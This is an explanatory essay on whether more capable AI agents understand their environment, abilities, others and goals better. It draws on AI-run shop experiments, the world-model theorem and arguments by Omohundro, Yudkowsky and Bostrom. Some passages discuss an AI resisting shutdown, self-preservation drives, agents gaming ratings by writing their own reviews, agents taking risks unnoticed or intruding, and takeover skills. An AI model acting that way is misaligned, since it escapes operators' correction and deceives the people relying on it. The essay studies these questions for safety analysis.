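# Whether more capable AI systems judge their own strategic situation better

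## What it means for an AI system to judge its own situation

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model writes an instruction, such as a web search or a payment, and the software carries it out. The result goes back to the model as text, which the model uses to choose its next instruction. Developers have connected agents to web browsers, code repositories, shops and laboratory instruments. An agent's strategic situation consists of the environment it is working in, what it can do, how people will respond, and what it is in effect pursuing. These facts determine what its actions will lead to, so what it achieves depends in part on whether it understands them accurately. Strategic judgement is the accuracy of the agent's beliefs about its situation and the soundness of the choices it bases on them.

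*Agentic Cognitive Depth* (Upreti, Sypherd and Belle, 2026) counts a piece of information as part of what an agent holds about the world when the agent can use it to choose, verify or revise later actions. "Belief" is used in that sense here and doesn't imply that the agent is conscious. For example, an agent that keeps directing customers to a certain payment account believes that the account exists.

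### An agent with a company credit card

In 2026 Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI agents in real businesses, put an agent called Luna in charge of a shop. Luna ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), the founders gave Luna $100,000 and a corporate credit card and told it to run the business, including managing its two human employees. Luna chose the stock, designed the logo and hired the staff. But it scheduled nobody for opening day and had to call in an employee at the last minute, according to SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026). By August it had dismissed a worker who was late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna first needed a reminder of its own policy.

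The credit card let Luna do more, but the unstaffed opening day suggests that an AI system can become able to do more without understanding its position better.

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a critical review of research on agents, objects that people use "more agentic" for several different changes, including a stronger model, richer software around the model and access to a more consequential environment. None of these implies the others, since a model can reason well without having authority to act, or hold broad credentials despite being weak. The review separates three kinds of improvement. Policy competence improves when the model selects more appropriate actions, or recovers from more kinds of error, while its interface stays fixed. Action coverage improves when the surrounding software exposes more tools, applications, devices or other agents.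 Assurance improves when authorisation, verification, containment and recovery become more reliable.

Policy competence corresponds to capability, which is how well a system performs tasks under a fixed set of tools and permissions. These are held fixed because changing them can change performance. Zhu and Cai cite a coding agent, SWE-agent, as evidence that redesigned commands for navigating and editing a repository change what the same class of model can accomplish. Action coverage makes up most of reach, which is the range of things an agent can observe and change, set by its tools, permissions, partners and running time.

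Accuracy of belief is not on the review's list and does not reduce to anything on it, as an earlier AI-run shop shows. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and Andon Labs had an agent called Claudius sell snacks and merchandise to Anthropic's staff. For the second phase, they replaced Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and added a customer database, a web browser and a display of what each item had cost. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Yet Claudius and a second agent acting as its chief executive were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January, unaware that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Claudius, which had no authority to hire, offered a staff member a job as security officer at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. It also announced that an employee named Mihir had become chief executive, after a vote meant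 only to choose the chief-executive agent's name.

A shop can make money even if its manager is wrong about who runs it. Better trading does require some true beliefs, such as those about costs and suppliers, but profit reflects only the beliefs that affect sales. Assurance is separate from both profit and true beliefs. Anthropic withheld the payment interface so that Claudius had to check with a human before every purchase, which protected the shop whatever Claudius believed about prices.

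Reach also affects belief in two ways. The cost display gave Claudius a fact it had lacked and made sales at a loss less likely. But every new power also makes more facts relevant. An agent that cannot enter contracts is not harmed by not knowing onion law, but once it can, the same ignorance becomes a defect in its strategic judgement, even though the model has not changed.

### Situational awareness and strategic awareness

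The older term "situational awareness" covers part of this idea. Cotra (2022), in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, used it for a cluster of skills: making predictions about oneself as distinct from the rest of the world, and understanding the outside forces that shaped one, one's position relative to actors who may have power over one, and how one's actions affect those actors. She put video game characters at the bottom of a spectrum because they show no sign of knowing about a world outside the game. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, could state that it was a language model trained by OpenAI, but could not consistently predict text describing its own architecture and training. Dogs are higher, since they seem to grasp that they are less likely to get yelled at if they steal food unobserved, and schoolchildren make subtler inferences about their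 teachers. In a later talk, *"Situational Awareness" Makes Measuring Safety Tricky*, Cotra (2023) called the concept fuzzy and expected it to break down into more specific measurements.

A narrower meaning is easier to test: a model's knowledge of what it is and of the circumstances in which it is running. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) uses the term in roughly this way, for systems that are aware that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or deployment. The Situational Awareness Dataset, a test for language models that Laine and co-authors published in 2024, also belongs to this narrower line of work. (The phrase has an unrelated use as well, which LessWrong's *Situational Awareness* notes: how well human decision-makers understand the state of AI.)

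The term "strategic awareness" comes from Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). A planning agent has it if the models it plans with represent fairly accurately the effects of gaining and keeping various kinds of power over people and the real-world environment. Carlsmith treats this as a matter of degree and offers a rough test. The agent should be able to answer questions such as what would happen if it had more computing power, or if it tried to stop humans from turning it off, about as well as humans can. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, fails because its models represent only the game.

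A model could have one kind of knowledge without the other. It might correctly report that it is a language model undergoing a test, yet have no idea what an agent could do with a rented server. Another model might accurately work out what a larger budget would make possible but be unable to tell whether it is still in training. The two terms overlap under Cotra's wide definition, which includes understanding how one's actions affect others. Under the narrow definition they refer to distinct abilities, and an agent could gain either first.

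Both terms require a system to use what it knows. For Carlsmith, even a system with sophisticated models of the world must also use them to make its plans, and Cotra rated GPT-3 low partly because it so often failed to use its knowledge. Some experimental evidence supports treating knowledge and use separately. In a 2025 study of agents operating an atomic-force microscope, which Zhu and Cai discuss, agents that answered questions about the field well were not reliably competent in the laboratory.

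Both terms come from arguments about AI systems taking power from people, and they cover the beliefs that matter for that. Strategic judgement is broader and includes cases like the onion contract and the empty shop on opening day.

### What the beliefs are about

An agent's strategic situation has four parts, and the agent can be right or wrong about each. Claudius was wrong about all four during the first phase of Project Vend in 2025. The errors in the table come from Anthropic's account of that phase.

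| Object of belief | What an accurate agent would know | What Claudius did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Environment | What state the world is in and what each action will do to it | Told customers to pay into an account it had made up |
| Own abilities | Which tasks it can complete, and how probably | Promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer |
| Other people and agents | Who they are, what they know and want, how they will respond | Cited a conversation with "Sarah" of Andon Labs, who did not exist |
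| Own goals | What its conduct in fact tends towards | Announced an end to discount codes, then offered them again within days |

The last row is the hardest to interpret. Claudius may have lost track of its plan to stop discounting. But Anthropic suspects that many of the errors happened because training for helpfulness led the models to do business like a friend who wants to be nice. If so, the plan was a poor forecast of what Claudius would do the next time a customer asked for a discount.

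Upreti and colleagues divide the same material further, into seven components. Four of them (domain knowledge, the effects of tools, the dynamics of the environment, and cause and effect) fall under the environment. Their self-model covers capabilities, knowledge boundaries and uncertainty, and they describe it as fragmentary in current agents. Their model of other agents covers users and adversaries, and they call it implicit and partial. Their task model comes closest to the fourth object, but it concerns the difference between what the user intended and what the user literally asked for, so an agent could get that right and still be mistaken about what it is pursuing.

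An agent can hold false beliefs through no fault of its own. The organisers told Claudius that it was using email when its messages went through Slack, a workplace chat service, and they did not tell it that the wholesaler it wrote to was Andon Labs. To test judgement fairly, evaluators have to consider what the agent could have inferred from the evidence it had.

### Scoring a forecast

Beliefs about one's own abilities are the easiest to score, because an agent can state its probability of success before it starts. Suppose an agent gives each of ten tasks a 90% chance of success and succeeds at six. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, and this agent's calibration is poor. Its overconfidence, the amount by which its predicted success rate exceeds its actual one, is 30 percentage points. Bad luck is unlikely to explain the gap, because if the tasks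 were independent and each had a true 90% chance of success, the agent would succeed at six or fewer in only about one of every 80 such sets.

Discrimination is a separate quality, the ability to tell in advance which tasks will succeed. The usual measure, AUROC, is the chance that the agent gave a randomly chosen success a higher probability than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. Six successes and four failures form 24 pairs. The agent gave every task the same probability, so all 24 pairs are ties and the AUROC is 12/24 = 0.5, the same as random guessing.

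With other forecasts for the same ten tasks, the measures give different results. If a success adds 1 to an agent's score and a failure subtracts 2, an agent acting on its own forecasts attempts a task only if it puts its chance of success above two thirds.

| Forecast | Overconfidence | AUROC | Net earnings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% for all ten | 30 points | 0.5 | −2 |
| 95% for the six successes, 82.5% for the four failures | 30 points | 1.0 | −2 |
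| 60% for all ten | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 90% for the six successes, 15% for the four failures | 0 | 1.0 | 6 |

The agent in the second row ranks the tasks perfectly but loses as much as the first, because it overestimates its chances and attempts all ten. The agent in the third row is perfectly calibrated and attempts none of them. The fourth forecast is slightly too low for the successes and too high for the failures, but its overconfidence is zero because these errors cancel in the average.

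### Three senses of "improves"

Whether strategic judgement improves depends on what one compares. One comparison is between an older model and a newer one, with the same tools and tasks. Cotra makes a claim of this kind when she expects situational awareness to probably grow with the scale and breadth of models. Project Vend cannot settle this claim, because its newer models were introduced along with new tools, new instructions and new agents to work with.

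Another comparison uses the same model but has it reason more about a single task, usually through a longer chain of thought, the text a model writes before it acts or answers. Anthropic did something similar when it prompted Claudius to double-check prices and delivery times before replying to a request. Claudius then quoted higher prices and longer waits, and both were more realistic. But it also used research tools while checking, so the extra reasoning cannot explain all of the improvement.

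The remaining sense is improvement with experience during a task. Upreti and colleagues distinguish this from fixed behaviour, which stays the same whatever the feedback, and from training that changes a model only between sessions. They propose testing it by giving an agent different kinds of error through its tools and checking whether it responds differently to each and revises its plan. Claudius's return to discounts is a failure in this sense, and Luna's lapse over its own policy looks like another. Such failures may come from the agent's setup rather than the model. Claudius relied on notes because the shop's full history would have overflowed its context window, the amount of text a model can process at once, and an agent cannot learn from an event that its notes leave out.

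Upreti and colleagues give an invented example to which all three senses apply. A coding agent must fix a failing test. It corrects a comparison in the code, runs the test again and gets a different failure. It then makes a second edit that restores the original mistake, and reports success without rerunning the test. A newer model might have avoided this, and so might the same model if it had reasoned more before the second edit or had a record of the first edit in view.

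## The proof that competent agents must contain a model of their environment

A coding agent that misjudges the effects of its edits will fail some tasks that a better-informed agent would complete. So competence seems to require true beliefs, at least about whatever the tasks depend on. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) formalized this intuition in *General agents contain world models*. They proved that if an agent does well enough at a wide enough range of multi-step goals, an observer can work out from its choices how its environment responds to each action. The error in the resulting model has an upper limit, which falls as the agent becomes more reliable or can handle longer goals.

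The theorem bears on an old dispute in robotics. Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that an agent could behave intelligently by reacting directly to the world, without building an internal representation of it. Many later agents learned to act without a built-in model. Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked whether such agents must still learn a model to become general.

### The environment, the goals and the agent

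The theorem treats the environment as a controlled Markov process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions and the probability that each action in each state leads to each possible next state. Suppose a warehouse robot is at a stiff gate. The state is "at the gate", the action is "push", and the gate opens with probability 0.3, regardless of how the robot got there. Anyone with a full list of these transition probabilities could simulate the environment. Richens and colleagues count an approximation of the list as a world model if its error has a known limit.

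A goal is a series of sub-goals that the agent must achieve in order, and the number of sub-goals is the goal's depth, n. A goal can also offer alternatives. In the paper's example, a maintenance robot can either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. To choose well, the robot has to compare the chance that the repair will fail with the chance that it won't find an engineer.

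The theorem applies to imperfect agents. An agent with failure rate δ achieves each goal with at least 1−δ times the best possible agent's probability. If the best possible agent achieves a goal 80% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 must achieve it at least 72% of the time. The theorem holds regardless of how developers trained the agent or how it works inside.

### How either-or goals reveal a probability

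Suppose an observer wants to find out how often the gate opens, but can only give the robot goals and watch its first move. The observer sets a goal that requires pushing the gate 25 times and can be met in two ways. The robot succeeds if it turns left first and the gate then opens at most k times, or if it turns right first and the gate opens more than k times. After the first move, the robot can only return to the gate and push again, so it can't influence the count. A good robot will therefore start with the move that matches the more probable outcome.

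The observer repeats this for each k from 0 to 25. When k is small the robot turns right, and when k is large it turns left. The probabilities around the switch come from the binomial distribution:

| k | Gate opens at most k times | Gate opens more than k times | Robot with δ = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 34% | 66% | Turns right |
| 7 | 51% | 49% | May turn either way |
| 8 | 68% | 32% | Turns left |

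A perfect robot switches at 7, which is the median number of openings. A robot with δ = 0.1 might not switch until 8, because 49% is more than nine tenths of 51%. Dividing the switching point by 25 gives an estimate of 0.28 or 0.32, both close to the true 0.3. The observer can do the same for every other state, action and outcome. The goal has a depth of 51, with one sub-goal for the opening move and two for each push (getting to the gate and pushing it, then seeing the required result).

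### The error bound and rare events

If P is the true probability, the number of openings in N pushes has a standard deviation of √(NP(1−P)). Richens and colleagues use Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how much probability can lie far from the average, to show that the switch must fall within 1/√(1−δ) standard deviations of the average count. Dividing by N, and replacing N with (n−1)/2, gives the bound:

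|estimate − P| ≤ √( 2P(1−P) / ((n−1)(1−δ)) )

For n = 51 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.105 when P = 0.5 and about 0.021 when P = 0.01. The second bound is about twice P. To bring the bound down to a tenth of P, n has to be about 220 when P = 0.5 and about 22,000 when P = 0.01.

Now suppose that each delivery to the warehouse has a 1% chance of bringing an inspector. The bound allows any estimate from zero to about 3%. Over 25 deliveries there is a 78% chance of no inspection, so a good agent bets on none. But a perfect agent would make the same choices in these either-or goals if inspections never happened, or if they came with 2.7% of deliveries. Other goals could reveal more. If only one action can bring an inspector and the goal is to meet one, an agent that never takes that action fails completely, so a competent agent has to know that the action can work, though it might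 not know how often. An agent that runs for long enough will probably meet an inspector, since the chance of at least one inspection over 100 deliveries is 63%.

In this formula, length matters more than reliability. Cutting δ from 0.1 to 0.01 lowers the bound by only about 5%, while raising n from 51 to 201 halves it. Even an agent with δ = 0.9 has the same bound as the agent above if it can keep up that modest performance on goals of depth 451. (For agents that are close to optimal on long goals, Richens and colleagues derive a sharper result, in which the error shrinks roughly as δ/√n plus 1/n.)

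These comparisons are between agents in the same environment with the same available actions, so they are about capability and not reach. They also cover only the maximum error, which is lower for a more competent agent, though its error on a particular transition could still be larger than a weaker agent's.

### The experiment, and agents that look one step ahead

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on records of random behaviour between 500 and 10,000 steps long, with ten agents for each length, and then recovered the transition probabilities from the agents' choices. With goals of depth up to 50, the average error was 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps and 0.034 for those trained on 10,000. For the agents trained on 10,000 steps, the error fell from 0.066 at depth 10 to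 0.032 at depth 100, and then barely changed up to depth 600.

Every agent failed completely on some goals, which makes δ equal to 1 by the theorem's definition, so the bound guarantees nothing. The recovered models were still fairly accurate, which suggests that good average performance may be enough to imply a usable model, at least in a small environment. This matters because no real agent does well at every goal.

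However, these agents planned with an explicit model learned from their training data. The experiment therefore shows that an observer can recover such a model from behaviour alone. It doesn't test Brooks's question of whether an agent built without a model develops one, so the argument depends on the proof to answer it.

The theorem also has a counterpart for agents that pursue only the immediate result of their next action. These agents only have to rank their actions. A robot that has to open the gate with its next action needs to know that pushing works better than pulling, but not whether pushing works 30% or 90% of the time. Richens and colleagues prove that even if such an agent chooses perfectly, its choices place no limits on any transition probability. Its choices are always compatible with an environment in which every action has the same effects, and those effects could have any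 probabilities. So the need to achieve several things in sequence is what forces an agent to learn how its environment works.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem assumes that the environment is finite and stationary, meaning that its transition probabilities never change, and that the agent can see the full state. Every state must also be reachable from every other, because the proof relies on the agent returning to try the same action repeatedly. The theorem therefore doesn't cover irreversible events, such as a shop going bankrupt or operators shutting an agent down for good, even though such events are some of the most important parts of an agent's strategic situation.

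The proof also does not cover opponents who adapt. An inspector who visits at random, on one day in ten on average, is part of the environment. If the inspector visits more often after finding something suspicious, the probabilities change and the environment is no longer stationary. Including the inspector's memory in the state could fix this, but the agent would then have to be able to see that memory.

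The agent's goals are given to it from outside, so the theorem doesn't address whether an agent knows what it is in effect pursuing. Of the four objects of belief in an agent's strategic situation, the theorem mainly concerns the environment, and it applies there only as far as the agent is competent. An agent might excel at long programming tasks without having been tested on goals that depend on how its operators respond. Its success would be evidence that it understands code, but the theorem would imply nothing about how well it understands its operators. The more general argument that reality corrects false beliefs needs further premises about which errors cause an agent to fail.

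### Randomised agents and hidden states

Two of the theorem's assumptions are false for language-model agents, which usually choose their outputs partly at random and see only what their tools return. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to such agents.

The result for randomised agents holds only if δ is below one half. Given an either-or goal, an agent can toss a coin to decide which alternative to pursue. It then has at least half the best possible chance of success, while its choices reveal nothing about the environment. When δ is below one half, the agent has to favour the more probable alternative wherever the gap is large, so the observer looks for the value of k at which its preference changes. With N trials, the bound becomes

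√(2P(1−P)L/N) + 2L/(3N) + 1/N, where L = ln(2(1−δ)/(1−2δ)).

For 25 trials and δ = 0.1, the maximum error rises from 0.105 to about 0.189 when P = 0.5, and from 0.021 to about 0.087 when P = 0.01. An error of 0.087 is nearly nine times the probability itself, so the guarantee for rare events, already weak in the original theorem, becomes even weaker.

In the extension to hidden states, Cifuentes proves that the same bound holds even if every state looks identical to the agent. This is possible because the goals refer to the true states and have no time limit. An agent that wanders at random will eventually reach the gate and push it as often as required, without ever knowing that it has done so. Only the first move requires intelligence, because to choose it correctly the agent has to know which outcome is more probable.

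If the goals refer to what the agent observes, the result no longer holds in general. When every state looks the same, all policies do equally well at such goals, so an optimal agent can know nothing about the transition probabilities. For example, an agent could be perfect at every goal about its observations without representing inspections, if inspections never affect what it sees. Cifuentes leaves open which parts of an environment an observer could recover in this setting. He also notes that penalizing slowness might make the theorem false, since wandering at random would no longer be optimal.

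Cifuentes strengthens the original result in one respect. With 25 pushes, the either-or goal described above covers more than 33 million possible sequences of successes and failures. He shows that for non-randomised agents, goals with just two sequences are enough, such as the gate opening three times in a row or failing to open eight times in a row. A real agent is more plausibly competent at goals like these.

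### Good predictions without the underlying structure

An agent with a list of transition probabilities can predict what will happen next, but may not know why. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested this difference using planetary orbits. Kepler's ellipses predict where a planet will be, while Newton's laws also explain the ellipses and can be used to calculate other things, such as the force on the planet.

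They trained a transformer, the kind of neural network behind current language models, on simulated orbits, and it accurately predicted the paths of planets in solar systems it had not seen. They then trained it further on a small set of examples that gave the force on a planet at each point. If the model's orbit predictions had relied on Newton's laws, this should have been easy to learn. Instead, its force predictions were poor, and the formula that best fitted them was a nonsensical law of gravity that differed between slices of the data.

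Vafa and colleagues built a more general test on the same idea. They create many small datasets in which the answer depends only on the true state, for instance by randomly assigning a 0 or a 1 to each possible position in a board game. They then fit the model to each dataset and look at its predictions for the missing answers. If the model represents the position, it should give the same answer for two sequences of moves that lead to the same position, and often different answers for sequences that lead to different positions. In the board game Othello, the models' predictions tended to depend on which moves were legal next rather than on the position itself. Models that did better on the test also learned related tasks better.

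These results are compatible with the theorem. The orbit model had no goals or actions, but it predicted positions accurately, so it had something close to a world model in Richens and colleagues' sense. It lacked structure that carried over to a new question, but the theorem does not require such structure. Combining the theorem with an earlier result, Richens and colleagues point out that an agent can be optimal for every goal in an environment without knowing which of two simultaneous events causes the other. For example, if a warning light always comes on just as an inspector arrives, an agent can plan around this without knowing whether the light summons the inspector or the inspector switches on the light. The difference only matters once somebody removes the light.

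Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, argue that the orbit model failed because of its design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and started each bin with a random code, so the model had to learn from scratch which positions were close together. Liu and colleagues found that it only partly succeeded, with a circular orbit appearing in its codes as four blurred clouds. Without a way to measure distance, the model couldn't calculate a force that depends on it. They gave a transformer the coordinates directly and added noise to its training data, and it learned to fit ellipses. When they also restricted it to the most recent positions, it learned Newtonian forces.

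When the transformer could see a long history, it fitted curves to it, and it found the forces only when it had less information. Size did not make up for bad design either. In a simpler experiment with 7,000 bins, making the codes 24 times as large helped little or not at all, and adding data helped less and less, but cutting the number of bins to 128 helped dramatically. These are small models of toy physics, and larger systems trained on varied data may behave differently. Still, they show that a model can make excellent predictions without finding the underlying structure, so its accuracy on familiar cases is weak evidence of its accuracy on unfamiliar ones.

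### Containing information and using it

An agent that contains an accurate model might not act on it. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (Agolli, 2026) distinguishes three ways a system can relate to information. A system contains information if someone could in principle recover it from the system's internal states. It uses the information if the information affects which conclusions it reaches and keeps. The information is available to the system's self-assessment if it affects the system's judgements about whether those conclusions are justified.

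The theorem establishes that an agent contains a model and that some of its choices depend on the information in that model. When the robot faces an either-or goal, its first move depends on how often the gate opens, so it uses that fact. But the proof requires competence only at a small family of these goals. An agent could get them all right and still ignore how often the gate opens when pursuing another goal, or be unable to state the probability when asked. Richens and colleagues say that they have not shown that an agent plans with its model. They also note that the method can underestimate what an agent knows, since an agent with an accurate model may still plan badly.

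Language models provide evidence of this gap. Agolli discusses a 2025 study by Orgad and co-authors, who trained a simple classifier to detect a model's errors from its internal states. For one model on one set of questions, the classifier separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.74 for asking the model whether its answer was true. Some models consistently gave a wrong answer even though the right one could be read from their internal states. But the classifiers worked poorly on other sets of questions, so they may have detected something narrower than a general sense of being wrong. Models also appear to use some of their internal information. In another study Agolli describes, the probability a model gave its own answer predicted whether it would back down when given contrary advice.

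A direct way to test what an agent can report about its environment is to ask it what an action will do. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026) took 2,170 steps from agents' real sessions with terminals, search engines, phones and other software, and had models predict what the software would return. Another model compared each prediction with the real output and scored it out of 100. GPT-5.4 scored 58.25, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 57.80, and the newer Claude Opus 4.8 scored 56.59. Opus 4.8 did better than Opus 4.6 on search and terminals but much worse at predicting the results of calls to external tools (54.93 against 69.90). Factual accuracy was the weakest of the five qualities that made up the score.

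A score of 58 doesn't mean that 58% of the predictions were right, and some outputs, such as search results, are hard for anyone to predict. Opus 4.6 may also have had an advantage, because most of the text-based sessions were its own. But the comparison gives no sign that newer models are automatically better at predicting their environment. When the Qwen Team trained one of its models specifically to predict what software would return, the model's score rose from 54.74 to 58.71, the highest in the test. The team also reports that agents given this kind of training performed better on seven benchmarks of practical tasks. The Qwen Team designed both the test and the training, so the result needs independent confirmation, but it suggests that better predictions can make an agent more capable, as well as the other way round.

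## The dispute over whether strategic judgement comes with capability

The proof that competent agents must contain a world model applies only to an agent's surroundings, to the extent that its tasks depend on them. There are two informal arguments that a capable AI system will also come to understand itself and the people it deals with.

### Why a system with goals would correct its beliefs

In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems will share certain tendencies, which he called drives, unless their designers counteract them. One is a drive towards self-knowledge. A system can change its own software and hardware. Some changes would ruin its ability to reach its goals, while others would help with everything it does from then on, so good changes are worth a lot of effort to find. To tell good changes from bad ones,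 the system has to predict how it would work after each change. That requires an accurate model of how it works now, so a system without one has a reason to build it.

Omohundro also expected such systems to approach the economist's ideal of a rational agent, which weighs the possible results of each action by their probabilities and revises those probabilities as evidence comes in. Suppose a shop agent can save $100 on every order by switching to a cheaper supplier, but loses $400 whenever that supplier is late. If the agent believes the supplier is late 5% of the time, it expects to gain $80 per order. If the true rate is 40%, switching loses an average of $60 per order, so acting on the false belief leaves the agent with less money, whatever it wants the money for.

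The argument extends to the agent's own goals. *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2009), the text of a talk by Omohundro, gives the example of a chess-playing system whose designers also want it to play checkers. Before it acts, the system has to decide which game to play and how to weigh one against the other, so it has a reason to clarify its goals.

All this shows that accurate beliefs would be useful to a system, but not that the system will acquire them. In decision theory, a test has value only if its result might change a decision. An agent that is certain the supplier is reliable puts the chance of that at zero, so it sees no reason to check. Overconfidence can therefore keep an agent from looking for the evidence that would correct it.

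Omohundro's argument also assumes that a system's goals govern most of what it does. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2015), in *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials*, doubts this. He says that the explicit goals in OpenCog, the AI project he works on, only guide the system's behaviour, because other processes also shape it and may redefine the goals. He adds that future AI systems won't be a random sample of possible minds, since people will build and teach them. These objections weaken Omohundro's claims about self-preservation more than his claims about belief, because people who build a system to be useful will try to correct at least the false beliefs that make it less useful.

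### Why training would correct beliefs but not goals

In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the institute, gave an argument that doesn't depend on what the system wants. Developers train a neural network by adjusting its parameters after each error, so that similar errors become less likely. A false belief leads to wrong predictions, and the adjustments that reduce those errors also remove the belief. A faulty way of forming beliefs causes errors on many subjects, so training corrects that too. Since there is roughly one right answer about what the world is like, all these corrections move the system's beliefs toward it.

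Yudkowsky argued that nothing similar happens to goals, because many different goals produce the same behaviour in training. A shop agent that wants satisfied customers and one that wants high ratings will act alike as long as only satisfied customers give high ratings. They will act differently once they work out how to write their own reviews. He compared this to human evolution, in which natural selection favoured people who left more descendants. Humans came to understand the world well enough to land on the Moon, but most don't aim to have as many descendants as possible. If he is right, strategic judgement should improve with capability even in a system whose goals are not the ones its developers intended.

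A common objection is that developers choose what training penalises, so they can shape a system's goals by penalising unwanted conduct as well as false predictions. Yudkowsky replies that no reliable measure exists of whether conduct is what people want. Human raters have to judge it, and they make predictable mistakes, so the system learns to satisfy the raters.

But this answer also limits his claim about beliefs, because training reliably corrects a false belief only if the score depends on actual outcomes. When a model predicts whether a program will run, its developers can check the prediction by running the program. When it recommends a negotiating strategy, they may have only somebody's opinion of the advice, and training then rewards whatever that person finds convincing.

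### Rare, unrepeatable and hidden facts

No such outcomes are available for many strategic facts. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that models may improve rapidly where success is easier to measure, as in coding and mathematics, but remain unreliable elsewhere.

Some facts affect outcomes too rarely for feedback to correct an agent's beliefs about them. Suppose one contract in 1,000 has a clause that lets the supplier cancel without notice, and an agent believes that no contract does. The agent would have to handle about 3,000 contracts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one such clause. Developers who see only its overall success rate are unlikely to notice the error. If correcting it raised the rate from 80% to 80.1%, a standard statistical test would need about 2.5 million contracts from each version of the agent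 to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Other facts come up only once. If operators shut an agent down for good, it learns nothing from the experience, though developers may use the record to train a successor. The agent's earlier history can also mislead it. If it has taken the same risk 50 times and nobody has noticed, all its feedback supports the belief that nobody will notice next time.

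People also hide some facts. A security team might plant fake passwords in a network to expose intruders, and a negotiator conceals the lowest price she would accept. In such cases feedback can strengthen a false belief. When a fake password opens what looks like a real account, an intruding agent becomes more confident, even though using the password has exposed it.

Research on human experts suggests the same. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded in 2009 that people develop trustworthy intuitions only when their environment is regular enough to learn and they get enough practice and feedback. They said firefighters and nurses often develop such intuitions, while stock pickers and long-term political forecasters don't. Intelligence doesn't make up for the missing feedback in the last two fields.

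The best reply is that a good reasoner doesn't have to experience everything. Yudkowsky's argument is about methods of forming beliefs, and a method that training has improved on millions of common questions may also work on rare ones. Language models also learn from text about other people's experiences, so a model can learn a lot about bankruptcy from the accounts of people who went through it.

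How much this helps depends on which fact is at issue. Bankruptcy law is much the same for a new shop as for the shops in the records. But text written before an agent's deployment can't describe who is monitoring that agent today, and someone may have planted the evidence the agent finds. The experiments on planetary orbits also showed that a model can predict familiar cases very well without learning anything that carries over to a new question. If scarce feedback matters as much as proponents of that argument think, newer models should improve most on strategic facts common to many situations and least on facts particular to their own.

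### Strategy as a separate skill

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) treats strategising, the ability to achieve distant goals and overcome opposition, as one of six "superpowers" that would help an AI system take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading guide to one of the book's chapters, lists the others as intelligence amplification (the system improving its own intelligence), social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. AI systems might have very different mixtures of these skills. For example, a system could be able to break into almost any computer but strategise badly, stealing files of no use to it or leaving traces that guarantee discovery.

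Bostrom's list also suggests a reply, because one strong skill can produce others. According to the reading guide, a system good at AI research might build its own social skills. A system good at hacking might steal money and hire human strategists. However, the system first has to recognise that its strategy is poor, which is itself a judgement about its abilities, and an overconfident system would not look for help.

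The AI researcher Richard Loosemore has argued that an AI system can't lack judgement in one area alone. Goertzel discusses this argument in an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. In Loosemore's example, a system stacks blocks on request, writes a sonnet, explains why a change to the sonnet's first line wouldn't scan, and correctly says that the programmer is testing its intelligence. The programmer then tells it to maximise human happiness, and it decides to put everyone on dopamine drips. Loosemore says that such a system would be ignoring a huge amount of what it knew about the programmer's intentions, and that a system that did this would have failed long before, for instance by writing a sonnet when asked to stack blocks.

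This is a good argument that a system is unlikely to be shrewd in conversation but absurd whenever the stakes rise. But a programmer can see at once whether the blocks are in the right place, and corrects the system if they aren't. Nobody can check a plan for human happiness that quickly, so success with blocks is weak evidence about the plan. The system might also understand exactly what the programmer meant and still pursue something else.

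### AIXI, an ideal reasoner that leaves itself out

Even unlimited computing power doesn't guarantee self-knowledge. The standard example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined in 2000. AIXI acts in turns. On each turn it sends an action to its environment and receives an observation and a reward. It treats every computer program that could produce these responses as a hypothesis about the environment, and it favours short programs. A program q that is ℓ(q) bits long has the weight 2^(−ℓ(q)), so a 10-bit program has eight times the weight of a 13-bit one. AIXI discards every program that conflicts with what it has observed, and then follows the plan π with the largest value of

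Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) × R(q, π)

where the sum covers the remaining programs and R(q, π) is the total future reward that the plan would earn if q were the true environment.

AIXI learns to do well in a very wide range of environments, but no computer could run it. It would have to determine which programs eventually respond and which run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this in every case. Since AIXI considers only worlds that a computer program could produce, and AIXI is not itself a computer program, it cannot consider a world that contains AIXI. Finite agents that reason by simulating whole worlds have a similar problem. An agent that simulates 1,000 candidate worlds uses more computation than it takes to run any one of them, so a world that includes the agent is too large to be a candidate.

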